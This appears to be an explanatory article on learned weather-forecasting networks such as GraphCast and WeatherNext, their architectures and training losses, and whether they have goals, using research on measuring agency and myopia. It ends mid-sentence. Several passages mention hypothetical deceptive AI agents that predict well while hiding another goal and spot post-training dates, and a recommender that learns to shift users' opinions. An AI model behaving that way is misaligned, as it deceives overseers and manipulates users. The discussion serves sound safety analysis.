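# Machine-learned weather models as predictors without goals

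## What is a learned weather model, and what would it mean for one to have a goal?

A learned weather model is a neural network that computes the future state of the atmosphere from its present state, using patterns it has learned from decades of recorded weather. GraphCast, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2022, is a typical example. A user gives it the current state of the global weather and the state six hours earlier, and the network predicts the state six hours from now. The user then runs the network again on the current and predicted states to get the weather twelve hours from now. Forty runs in total produce a ten-day forecast. Other learned weather models include Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet, GenCast and Aurora.

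*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) represents each state of the weather on a global grid of 721 by 1,440 points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has five numbers for the surface, such as temperature and rainfall, and six more, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 pressure levels. That makes 227 numbers per point and about 236 million per state. The model produces the full ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine-learning chip.

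### The basic terms

The older method is physics-based forecasting, or numerical weather prediction. A supercomputer starts from an estimate of the current weather and solves the equations that govern the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physics-based system that Lam and colleagues compared with GraphCast. That system took around an hour to produce a ten-day forecast. Experts improve such systems by finding better equations and approximations. A larger archive of past weather does not directly make them more accurate, whereas a learned model gets its skill from the archive.

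The archive is usually a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather on a regular grid by combining observations with a physical model. Most learned models use ERA5, which ECMWF produces. These networks therefore learn from a record that a physics-based model has helped to fill in, rather than from raw thermometer readings.

A forecast step is one application of the network, which predicts the state a few hours ahead from the present state. A rollout is a long forecast made by feeding each predicted state back in as the next input. Lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it predicts. GraphCast advances six hours per step, so the fourth step of its rollout has a lead time of 24 hours.

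Training adjusts the network's internal numbers (GraphCast has 36.7 million) to lower a single figure, the training loss, which here measures how far the forecast is from the recorded weather. Lam and colleagues computed the loss on ERA5 states from 1979 to 2017 and kept the years from 2018 onward for testing. Once training ends, the internal numbers stay fixed.

### What counts as a goal

The question of whether a weather model has goals arises because foresight and purpose often occur together. Animals, firms and chess programs look ahead in order to act. GraphCast also looks ahead, but nobody suspects it of wanting any particular weather. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals competently, and some prominent researchers have called for systems that are deliberately not agents, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024).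 A network that forecasts ten days ahead and has no goals would be a working example of such a system.

Here, a goal is a preference over states of the world that makes a system choose its outputs for their effects. One way to test for a goal is to change those effects and see whether the outputs change. Suppose two human forecasters both announce a severe storm. The first exaggerates it because she wants people to leave the coast. If she learned that exaggerated warnings make people stay at home, she would announce something else. The second reports what she expects to happen, and she would report the same thing however people responded, as long as their response didn't affect the storm. She is a goalless predictor, at least in her forecasts, because she doesn't choose them for their effects.

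*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a formal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if its customers were more or less sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

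Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it aims with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Aiming right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and aiming left with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter reverses the cheese probabilities, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Aiming left now gets the cheese with probability 0.70, so a mouse that is after cheese starts aiming left. It would also start aiming left if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice became so bad that the mouse usually landed opposite to where it aimed.

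A changed output isn't enough by itself, because outputs can change for many reasons, so Kenton and colleagues add a check. The experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's choice and everything downstream of it, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it does. If the mouse had been adapting its choice to the cheese's location in order to get the cheese, it should now stop. A similar cut separates what a system values for its own sake from what it values as a means. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the state of the ice.

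This procedure yields a yes or a no. MacDermott and colleagues object that it also depends on labelling some variables in the model as "mechanisms" (the rules by which other variables behave), and that the same situation can come out as containing an agent or not according to how the modeller draws it. They propose a graded measure instead, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an observer may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The observer picks a candidate goal, written as a utility function U that assigns a value to each outcome. For each level of success at U, from the worst attainable to the best, the observer constructs the most random behaviour that reaches that level. The score is the margin by which the best-fitting of these behaviours predicts the system's real choices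 better than blind guessing does:

MEG = max over π\* of E[ Σ ( log π\*(choice | observation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π\* is one of the constructed behaviours, n is the number of options at each choice, the sum runs over the system's choices, and E is the average over what the system actually does. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting behaviour does too, and it gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing by coin toss gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

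One weakness of MEG is that it describes behaviour only in the situations the system actually encounters, so two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. Its inventors suggest that interventions of the kind Kenton and colleagues use might separate true goals from patterns that only look like goals under familiar conditions, which would make the two approaches complementary.

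### A thermostat, a physics simulator and GraphCast

Kenton and colleagues themselves discuss the thermostat. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It does not adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt and counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

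They do not discuss weather forecasting, so the following applies their test to cases they did not consider. A physics simulator is the easy case. Suppose farmers began responding to frost forecasts by lighting thousands of heaters. The simulator would solve the same equations from the same starting state and predict the same frost. If the heaters warmed the air enough to matter, the forecast would be wrong. If we count the meteorologists who maintain the simulator as part of the system, then the system does adapt, since they would notice the errors and correct them, but the purpose plainly belongs to the meteorologists.

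The finished GraphCast network does not adapt either, because its internal numbers are fixed and it has no input that could indicate that its forecasts now have different effects. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems that engineers train by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding them for the results of their actions. Such a system may have learned to pursue its reward very effectively, yet it too is fixed after training and would change its policy only if someone retrained it. If the test gives this result for nearly every frozen network, then it is weak evidence that GraphCast has no goal.

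The boundary should therefore include training, and we can then ask which changes in the world would lead training to produce a different network. A change in the loss would do so. If the designers gave more weight to errors in the stratosphere, they would get a network with somewhat different forecasts. In that limited sense, training and network together form an agent whose utility is a low score. A change in the laws of weather would also produce a different network, but only through the score, because different weather makes different predictions accurate. If the score didn't depend on the weather, a change in those laws would no longer affect the network, just as the mouse loses interest in the ice once position has no bearing on cheese.

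A change in what people do with the forecasts, however, would make no difference to training. The ERA5 record for 1979 to 2017 was complete before GraphCast produced its first forecast. Even if its forecasts later prompt a coastal evacuation or change the price of gas, the squared errors against that record would be the same, and training would produce the same network. This kind of training is consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal depends on what the model's deployed predictions cause.

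Past data is not always harmless in this way. Kenton and colleagues examine a system that recommends content and is scored on predicted clicks, which come from a model of the user. An earlier analysis had judged such a system safe because it gains nothing by shifting the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the engineers obtained the user model. If they fitted it to past clicks, then a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and the system would learn to recommend different things. It would then be adapting to its influence on people, which is what the test is designed to detect. GraphCast differs from this system because its training records contain no reactions to GraphCast, whereas click records contain people's reactions to recommendations.

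GraphCast's MEG score depends heavily on the choice of target. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero towards anything it cannot affect, so GraphCast has no measurable goal-directedness towards the weather in any model where forecasts don't affect the atmosphere. Measured towards its own outputs, GraphCast would get the maximum score, but so would any other system that always gives the same output for the same input, provided the candidate utility functions are flexible enough. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about language models and the text they produce, and conclude that measuring this would not be very insightful. The more interesting targets are the things people do after reading a forecast. Computing MEG for those would require trying out different forecasters in the world and recording the results, whereas the published experiments involve nothing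 larger than a grid of forty squares with a cliff along one edge. Even a low score would not show that GraphCast has no goal, since it might be directed at something that nobody thought to measure.

### Predicting far ahead, learning from distant errors, preferring distant outcomes

People who describe a network as thinking long-term may mean any of three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

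The simplest case is predicting far ahead. Eclipse tables do this for centuries and GraphCast does it for ten days. Language models sometimes do it too. The Alignment Forum post *how llms are and are not myopic*, whose author supplied the ideas but had GPT-4 write most of the text, gives the example of a chess game written out as text. A network can predict the next move better if it works out how the opponent is likely to reply several moves later. Here the future is only information that helps with the present output.

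Learning from distant errors is a property of training. A transformer, the usual design for language models, processes text piece by piece and can use the internal results it computed for earlier pieces. Training therefore adjusts early computations to help with later predictions as well as the immediate one. As *how llms are and are not myopic* notes, a network given the words "The Eiffel Tower" immediately starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The post describes this as the network valuing later accuracy, which seems too strong. The example shows that training gave early computations credit for later success, and we can say this without ascribing values to the network.

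A commenter on the post illustrates the mechanics with a toy model of three quantities, x, y and z. One part of a network reads x. A second part uses that reading to predict y, and a third uses the same reading, together with the true y, to predict z. If the part that reads x has limited capacity, training will give up some accuracy on y to gain accuracy on z. Training puts no such pressure on the part that predicts y, because its output never reaches the part that predicts z. If training instead feeds in the predicted y in place of the true one, the prediction of y affects the prediction of z. Training will then adjust the part that predicts y partly to improve the prediction of z, unless the programmers block the training signal from flowing backwards through the predicted y.

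GraphCast was trained with a version of this second arrangement. Lam and colleagues first scored single forecast steps (one-step training), then rollouts of increasing length, up to twelve steps, or three days (multi-step training). Multi-step training can adjust earlier outputs to reduce the errors they cause later in the rollout. So training took into account the consequences of GraphCast's outputs within the rollout, but not in the outside world. Training rollouts stopped at three days, while users run the forecasts out to ten.

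Preferring distant outcomes differs from both of these. A system with such a preference would choose its present output because of what that output brings about next week. *how llms are and are not myopic* calls a system that entirely lacks this property "consequence-blind", and holds that ordinary training on existing text aims at consequence-blind prediction, since the text does not depend on what the network does. In the toy example, both human forecasters look days ahead, but only one is trying to get something done. MacDermott and colleagues show formally that when all of a system's influence on a distant outcome passes through some nearer state, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer state as towards the distant outcome. This is of some practical help, because an agent pursuing an outcome next week would then leave evidence in what it does about tomorrow.

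### Myopic training and myopic cognition

"Myopic" means concerned only with the present output, not its consequences. Researchers apply the word both to training signals and to what a network has learned, and much confusion comes from switching between the two meanings.

"Myopic" has a fairly exact meaning when applied to training signals. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) defines myopic training as training in which no error signal passes back to earlier positions in the text. The paper uses it to test why networks compute things early that turn out useful later. Training may have pushed them to prepare in advance, or the features that help with the present word may happen to help with later words too. Blocking the backward signal rules out the first explanation and leaves the second. By this definition, one-step training of a weather model is myopic and multi-step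 training isn't. Myopic training may well reduce skill. From informal experiments with four ordinary and four myopic language models, *how llms are and are not myopic* reports that the loss of performance was minimal at 117 million parameters and grew with size up to 1.5 billion, but the post gives no figures and cautions against relying on the result.

Myopic cognition is a property of the trained network, and it is much less well defined than myopic training. *Open Problems with Myopia* says that nobody has yet defined it precisely, and that myopic training may produce it but is not sufficient for it. For example, a chess coach could mark each of a student's moves as soon as it is made, based on the chance of winning it leaves. Each mark applies to a single move, but the student will still learn to play for the win, because that is how to get good marks. The reverse is also possible, since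 a network trained on errors three days out may learn only a good approximation to fluid dynamics.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a myopic predictor as one that would make each output the best prediction available and would never choose an early output to make later predictions easier. They are writing about language models, and they treat myopia as an assumption about a trained network that can't be inferred from how it was trained. The same training might have produced a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that tries to minimise its loss, an agent that tries to maximise its long-run accuracy, or even a deceptive agent that predicts well for now but has a different goal. If we know only that a network was trained on a prediction task, they argue, it could do anything in circumstances unlike those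 of its training.

Some items on that list seem implausible for GraphCast. A deceptive agent would need some notion of its own training and of a world in which it might later achieve its goals, and it is hard to see how a network could learn either from forty years of data on pressure, wind and humidity. This is a reason for confidence about GraphCast, but it depends on what is in the training data, not on anything about prediction in general.

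That leaves two possible explanations for why weather models lack goals. The first is that learning to predict does not by itself create goals, even when the predictions reach far ahead and training counts distant errors. If so, a network that forecast economies or conversations equally well would also lack goals. The second is that weather models lack goals because of their particular data and loss. The data record physical quantities and contain no purposes to imitate, and the loss compares forecasts with past weather, which no forecast can change. Both explanations imply that GraphCast has no goals, and they differ only about models trained on other data or with another loss.

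## How do the five models forecast days ahead?

All five models forecast days ahead by rollout, and none computes day ten directly. They differ in how the network moves information around the globe, how long each step is, whether they produce one forecast or many, and what data they were trained on. GraphCast is the best one to follow from end to end because Lam and colleagues describe every connection in it and Google's current models still share its overall design.

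### One step of GraphCast

GraphCast takes in 474 numbers for each of the 1,038,240 points on its 0.25° grid. Of these, 454 are the values of 227 weather quantities now and six hours earlier, so the input includes how the weather is changing. Lam and colleagues found in early experiments that two states gave better forecasts than one, and that a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory. Another fifteen numbers give the incoming sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, the local time of day and the time of year, for the previous, present and coming steps. The last five are constants that give the height of the surface, the point's position on the globe, and whether it is land or sea.

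The latitude-longitude grid is poorly suited to the main computation because lines of longitude converge near the poles and crowd the points together. A component called the encoder therefore transfers the data to a mesh of 40,962 almost evenly spaced nodes. To build the mesh, Lam and colleagues started with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. They split each triangle into four, pushed the new corners out to the surface of the sphere, and did this six times. Each node collects information from an average of about 40 nearby grid points, and small neural networks condense that information into 512 numbers. Training, rather than a person, determines what these numbers represent.

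The processor then runs 16 rounds of message passing, in which neighbouring nodes exchange information. Write v for the numbers held at a node and e for those held on an edge, the link between two nodes. In each round, one small network f computes a message for every edge from the edge itself and the nodes at its two ends. A second small network g updates every node from its own numbers and the sum of the messages that arrive:

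e′ = f(e, v_sender, v_receiver)

v′ = g(v_receiver, Σ e′)

GraphCast adds the results to the old values of e and v before the next round. Each of the 16 rounds has its own f and g, but within a round they are the same everywhere on Earth, so the calculations for the Sahara and the Southern Ocean differ only in their inputs.

The mesh keeps the edges from every stage of the splitting. By geometry, the shortest are roughly 110 kilometres long and the longest about 7,000. With only the shortest edges, 16 rounds could carry information no further than about 1,800 kilometres. The long edges put any two of the original twelve corners at most three rounds apart, so the state of a whole ocean basin can affect what the network computes for one storm.

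Finally, the decoder brings the result back to the grid. Each grid point collects information from the three corners of the mesh triangle it lies in, and a last small network turns this into 227 numbers. These are changes rather than values, and GraphCast adds them to the present state:

next state = present state + computed change

GraphCast's network outputs changes to the current weather, so an output of all zeros would forecast that the weather stays exactly as it is. Training only has to teach the network those changes. The encoder, processor and decoder together contain 36.7 million internal numbers, or parameters. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's machine-learning chips.

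From the third step of a rollout on, when GraphCast is forecasting more than twelve hours ahead, both of its input weather states are its own earlier predictions. Only the information about sunlight, time and geography still comes from outside the model.

### How GraphCast did against the physics-based forecast

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, which they call the top system of its kind in the world. They scored both systems on the weather of 2018, a year outside GraphCast's training data. The comparison covered 69 quantities, such as wind at a given pressure level, at 20 lead times from 12 hours to ten days, for a total of 1,380 targets. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them.

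That percentage counts wins but doesn't measure their size. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard summary of the large-scale weather pattern, GraphCast's error was roughly 7 to 14% lower than that of HRES. HRES's wins were mostly in the stratosphere, where GraphCast's training loss gave errors very little weight. When Lam and colleagues left out the two highest of the 13 levels they scored, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets. The scorecard omitted rainfall because ERA5's rainfall record has known biases.

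To compare the two systems fairly, Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5, and HRES against the starting states of later HRES forecasts, so that neither began with an error caused only by a mismatch in the reference data. GraphCast's forecasts become blurry at long range, which lowers their average error when the exact position of a storm is uncertain. HRES forecasts do not blur, so HRES might have lost for that reason alone. To test this, Lam and colleagues fitted the best possible blurring filter to each system and compared them again. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of the targets, so blurring accounts for little of its lead.

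It also did well on events it had no special training for. For tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2021, its median error in the storm's position was lower than that of HRES, and the difference was statistically significant from 18 hours to 4.75 days ahead. For atmospheric rivers, the narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the rain on the US west coast, it improved on HRES by 25% at short lead times and 10% at long ones. It was better than HRES at identifying extreme heat five and ten days ahead, but worse at 12 hours.

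### What the other four do differently

FourCastNet, also from 2022, uses waves to spread information across the weather map. Richards describes the procedure in *Foundational Deep Learning Models for Global Weather Forecasting*. The network cuts the map into patches and applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the map as a sum of waves, from some that span the globe to others only a few patches long. A small network then adjusts the strength of each wave and removes the weakest, and the inverse transform turns the waves back into a map. Because every wave extends over the whole map, adjusting one affects every place, so a single block of the network can spread information as far as GraphCast does in several rounds. FourCastNet has eight such blocks, forecasts in six-hour steps, and handles only 20 quantities per grid point.

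FourCastNet's second version replaced the ordinary Fourier transform, which treats the Earth as a flat rectangle, with one designed for a sphere. Reviewing earlier work, Lam and colleagues say that models of FourCastNet's generation were beginning to approach the accuracy of the physics-based forecast on a few quantities, up to seven days ahead. Richards reports that in a later comparison on two heatwaves and a winter storm, FourCastNet had the largest bias at the peak of the Pacific Northwest heatwave and the largest errors in the Texas storm.

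Pangu-Weather addresses a different problem, the errors that each step passes on to the next. It consists of four separately trained networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and a forecast uses the longest steps that fit. A forecast for 31 hours ahead takes three steps (24 + 6 + 1), and one for seven days takes seven, where GraphCast needs 28. The drawback is that forecasts for neighbouring hours can come from quite different chains of steps. Hour 24 takes one step and hour 23 takes six (6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1), so the two may not fit together smoothly.

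Each of Pangu-Weather's networks uses attention, a method of computing how much each patch of atmosphere should draw on the others in a surrounding three-dimensional block. Its designers added a learned correction that depends on latitude and height. Richards cites a test on 13 cyclones in the northwest Pacific, where Pangu-Weather's global errors were generally lower than those of two physics-based systems beyond 12 hours but higher at the shortest lead times. GraphCast soon achieved lower errors than Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 targets that Pangu-Weather's developers had reported.

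Each of these models gives a single forecast, which is a limitation because small gaps in our knowledge of today's weather grow into large differences within days. If a hurricane might pass either east or west of an island, a single forecast can only show one track or blur the storm across both. An ensemble, a set of forecasts whose differences reflect the uncertainty, can show both tracks and how likely each is. If 15 of 50 forecasts take the storm over the island, the estimated chance of a direct hit is 30%.

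GenCast makes ensembles by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), by Alet, Price and colleagues, who built GenCast's successor, explains the method. For each 12-hour step, GenCast starts with random noise and removes it in stages, guided by the two preceding weather states, until a plausible next state remains. Repeating this for 30 steps produces a 15-day forecast, and starting from different noise produces a different forecast. GenCast has about 57 million parameters and was the first learned model to clearly outperform ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, at high resolution. Its weakness is speed, because each step requires many passes through the network.

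Aurora differs mainly in its training data. Its developers trained it on nine datasets besides ERA5, with different grids, quantities and pressure levels. Its encoder has separate weights for each quantity and compresses any number of pressure levels into three internal ones. The 48-layer processor halves the resolution twice to work on broad patterns, then restores it. Users can adapt the trained network to a new task with a much smaller dataset. Science News' *A new AI-based weather tool surpasses current forecasts* lists ocean waves, tropical cyclones and air pollution among these tasks. Aurora predicted Typhoon Doksuri's route to the Philippines from data recorded four days earlier, while the official forecast had the storm going elsewhere.

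According to Richards, learned models match or beat physics-based ones on global average error at lead times of two to ten days. Richards also describes a comparison over 50 tropical cyclones, in which Aurora, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the second FourCastNet predicted the tracks better than the physics-based models in most ocean basins but made the storms too weak. Stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre. The best physics-based models predicted central pressures of 982 to 988 hectopascals, while three of the learned models predicted 992 and FourCastNet predicted 996.

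The table compares the five models with the two Google models that followed them. Sizes given in layers or blocks refer to the processor. The forecast ranges for FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather come from their early tests, but any of these models can run for longer.

| Model | Weather input | Step | Range | Output | Size | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | One state, 20 quantities per point | 6 hours | 7 days | Single forecast | 8 blocks | ERA5 |
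| Pangu-Weather | One state, 69 quantities per point | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours | 7 days | Single forecast | Four networks | ERA5 |
| GraphCast | Two states, 227 quantities per point | 6 hours | 10 days | Single forecast | 36.7 million parameters | ERA5 |
| GenCast | Two states | 12 hours | 15 days | Ensemble of 50 | About 57 million parameters | ERA5, later also ECMWF's operational analyses |
| Aurora | Two states, quantities vary | 6 hours | Up to 10 days | Single forecast | 48 layers | ERA5 and nine other datasets |
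| WeatherNext 2 | Two states, 84 quantities per point | 6 hours | 15 days | Ensemble of 64 | Four networks of about 180 million parameters | ERA5 and operational analyses |
| WeatherNext 3 | Two states and 12 hourly satellite images | 6 hours, with hourly values inside each step | 15 days | Ensemble of 64 | Two networks of 32 layers | As above, plus satellite images, rainfall estimates, weather stations and cyclone records |

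### The models now in use

The five are now mostly of historical interest. Google's specifications for the WeatherNext family list GraphCast and GenCast as earlier versions, still available for research and benchmarking. Google introduced their replacement in *WeatherNext 2* (November 2025).

WeatherNext 2 produces an ensemble with what Alet and colleagues call a functional generative network, which does not need GenCast's repeated removal of noise. At each step, the system draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into every layer of the network, which slightly alters its computation. The same 32 numbers apply over the whole globe, so a draw that shifts a storm tends to shift the surrounding weather consistently. These draws represent the randomness of the weather itself. To account for the chance that the network has learned something wrong, Alet and colleagues trained four networks from different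 random starting points and took an equal share of the forecasts from each.

WeatherNext 2 makes a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast because each step needs only one pass, even though each of its networks is about three times as large and takes twice as many steps. Alet and colleagues report that it beat both GenCast and ENS on a range of accuracy measures and predicted cyclone tracks significantly better.

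WeatherNext Cyclones uses the same method and deals with the problem of storm strength. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* that August, the developers trained one model on global weather and a historical archive of nearly 5,000 storms. It predicts where a cyclone will go, how strong it will be and how far its winds will extend. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center used it in 2025 when forecasting Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening and landfall in Jamaica. The ensemble had 50 members that year and now has 1,000, so that it can pick up rare outcomes.

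WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts storm strength well from data at 28 kilometres, the same spacing as GraphCast. Meteorologists had assumed that this required very fine grids, because the processes that determine a storm's strength take place close to its core. Google DeepMind says that how the model does so well at that resolution is an open research question. The result suggests that earlier models made cyclones too weak at least partly because of what they were trained on.

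WeatherNext 3, which Google released in August 2026, no longer depends entirely on analyses. An analysis is like a reanalysis, but for the current weather. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeatherNext 3* that ECMWF's latest available analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old. Satellite images arrive within about an hour. At 14:00, the latest analysis describes the weather at 06:00, whereas the latest satellite image shows it at 13:00. WeatherNext 3 uses both, so it can start a new forecast every hour. Forecasts started between the main six-hourly runs cover only 48 hours.

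The network still forecasts six hours at a time, but each step now takes the two preceding six-hour windows and produces all the hourly values for the next one. The system feeds some of these outputs, including predicted satellite images, into the next step and only publishes others. Rasp and colleagues also trained the network on readings from ships, buoys and roughly 20,000 weather stations, keeping 5% of the land stations out of training. They report substantially lower temperature errors than those of competing global models, even at the held-out stations.

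Google reports rainfall error scores up to 50% lower than those of physics-based forecasts, measured against a NASA satellite product. This claim needs more caution because Google trained WeatherNext 3 to predict that same product, which gives it an advantage over a model that wasn't. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* also says that live evaluations by Brightband, a separate forecasting company, rank WeatherNext 3 as the most accurate global model.

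ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF (2025) reported improvements of up to 20% on measures such as cyclone tracks and about a thousandfold reduction in the energy needed for a forecast. In January 2026 Nvidia released a family of open models called Earth-2. According to the company's announcement, as reported by the trade magazine Meteorological Technology International, one Earth-2 model forecasts more than 70 quantities up to 15 days ahead, another predicts local storms over the next six hours, and a third estimates the current state of the atmosphere in seconds, a job that takes hours on a supercomputer. The family also includes FourCastNet3, a descendant of the original FourCastNet.

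An ECMWF prototype named AI-DOP, for direct observation prediction, departs most from GraphCast's design. It learns from observations alone and uses no analysis or reanalysis. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the model processes the latest 30 hours of measurements in five six-hour windows to build an internal picture of the atmosphere, then forecasts from it. The measurements come from satellites, weather stations, ships, aircraft and balloons. Forecasts can be ready within minutes of the newest observations. ECMWF runs two versions every day, with grids of about 100 and 30 kilometres, but so far they use a limited subset of the available observations.

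### What the designs leave out

Each of these systems outputs a description of future weather. None of them chooses an action or ranks possible outputs by how desirable their results would be. A chess program generates many possible futures, compares them, and picks the move that leads to the best one. WeatherNext, an ensemble model, uses random numbers to generate a thousand possible cyclones but does not choose among them, and people at a hurricane centre decide how to respond.

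The networks' outputs can still affect what people do, as the forecasts for Melissa did in Jamaica. Within a rollout, a network's outputs also affect its own later inputs. This is the closest any of these designs comes to acting on something, but it changes only a predicted weather state in the computer's memory.

The designs also have no memory between forecasts. When GraphCast runs on Tuesday, it has no information from Monday's run, including whether that forecast was right. It improves only if someone retrains it. Lam and colleagues trained four versions on records ending in successive years from 2017 to 2020, and the version with the latest data forecast 2021's weather better than the one with the earliest. AI-DOP carries information forward through its 30 hours of observations, but only while preparing a single forecast.

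A past forecast can affect a later one in one indirect way. ECMWF makes each analysis by combining new observations with a short-range forecast, so every starting state depends partly on an earlier prediction. That prediction currently comes from the physics-based system. If an agency used a learned model instead, the model's input would depend partly on its own past output, although new observations would keep correcting it.

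Finally, no input describes the model. GraphCast's 474 numbers per point cover weather, sunlight, time and geography, and WeatherNext 3 also receives satellite images and station details such as elevation. Neither model receives information about its training or its users. The input closest to such information is the date. GraphCast receives the time of day and the time of year, but not the year itself. Aurora, as Richards notes, receives the absolute time, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. In principle, a network could use this to distinguish dates in its training period from later ones, as a deceptive agent would need to do, although weather data gives it no evident reason to treat them differently.

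One argument about GraphCast is that its training data was complete before it made any forecasts. More recent training data weakens this argument. Google trained the production version of WeatherNext 3 on data up to 30 June 2026, and by then forecasters had been using earlier WeatherNext models for at least a year. People's reactions to those forecasts could in principle have affected the data. For instance, a ship that steers around a predicted storm takes its readings somewhere else. Any such effects must be very small, since the atmosphere itself hardly responds to forecasts, but the data is no longer completely independent of the model family's forecasts.

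A language model that only predicts text also has no built-in action to choose and starts afresh with each new text, so those two features can't be what distinguishes a weather model from systems that cause more concern. The weather model's lack of any information about itself is a better candidate, because language models learn from text that includes a great deal about language models, the people who train them and the uses people make of them.

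## Does training reward only the next step?

For most of GraphCast's training, the loss covers only the next six hours. In the last 3.5% of updates, it covers rollouts of up to three days, so training adjusts each output partly for the errors it causes later. GraphCast's training as a whole therefore isn't myopic, though nearly all of its updates are. Pangu-Weather and GenCast use only one-step training, and both still forecast a week or more ahead.

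### GraphCast's loss, term by term

Each update starts from 32 dates that the training program draws at random from the ERA5 record. GraphCast makes a forecast from each date, and the program compares it with what ERA5 shows. Lam and colleagues turn the differences into a single number:

loss = average over dates, lead times and grid points of [ a × Σ s × w × (forecast − record)² ]

The sum Σ runs over the 227 quantities at a grid point. Because the difference is squared, an error of 4 degrees counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 degree, and overestimates count as much as underestimates of the same size.

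The factor s puts all the quantities on a common scale. Wind, pressure and humidity have different units, and some change much faster than others, so Lam and colleagues divided each squared error by the variance of that quantity's six-hour changes. On this scale, a forecast of no change has an average error of about 1 for every quantity at the first step.

The weight w sets how much each quantity matters. For the six atmospheric variables, it is proportional to the pressure of the level, a proxy for air density. An error at 1,000 hectopascals counts 20 times as much as one at 50, and the levels at 50 hectopascals and higher up share 0.66% of the total weight. Temperature near the ground has a weight of 1.0, as much as an atmospheric variable has at all 37 levels combined. The other four surface quantities have 0.1 each. Lam and colleagues tuned these surface weights until the model did about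 equally well on every variable.

The factor a is the area that a grid point represents. Without it, the crowded points near the poles would count for far more than their share of the Earth's surface.

The loss averages errors over lead times without weighting them, so in a twelve-step rollout, an error at 72 hours counts as much as the same error at six hours. The weights elsewhere in the loss reflect what the designers wanted the model to predict accurately. No term depends on whether the weather is pleasant or dangerous, so a forecast of a hurricane and a forecast of calm have the same loss if they are equally far from the record.

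### How rollouts enter training

GraphCast's training took 311,000 updates. In the first 300,000, the network received two recorded states and the loss covered one predicted state. The other 11,000 used rollouts, which began at two steps and grew by one step every 1,000 updates until they reached twelve. For this phase, Lam and colleagues used a learning rate (the setting that scales each adjustment to the network) more than 3,000 times smaller than its earlier peak. Because each rollout contains multiple steps, these 11,000 updates account for about a fifth of the forecast steps computed during training.

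To see what a rollout changes, reduce the weather to a single number and the rollout to two steps. Let f be the network, x₀ the recorded starting value, x₁ = f(x₀) the first forecast and x₂ = f(x₁) the second. If the recorded values are y₁ and y₂, the loss is (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)². Its sensitivity to the first forecast is

2(x₁ − y₁) + 2(x₂ − y₂) × f′(x₁)

where f′(x₁) measures how strongly the second forecast responds to the first. The first term comes from the first forecast's own error, and one-step training contains nothing else. The second term comes from the later error, and it can push x₁ away from the most accurate value if that makes x₂ more accurate. In GraphCast's longest training rollouts, the error at 72 hours sends corrections back in this way through all the earlier outputs.

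Running a rollout during training doesn't guarantee such corrections. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) describes a weather model trained with the "pushforward trick". The program runs the early steps of a rollout, scores only the last one, and blocks corrections from passing back to the steps before it. The network learns to cope with flaws in its own output, but it isn't trained to make an earlier output more useful for later steps, so the training is still myopic, however long the rollout. GraphCast's method is also still in use. The model in *Learning to Advect* (2026) was trained on rollouts of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 six-hour steps, with 1,000 updates at each length and corrections passing through the whole rollout.

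### What longer rollouts do to the forecast

Squared error favours the average of the possible outcomes. If those outcomes have mean m and variance v, then

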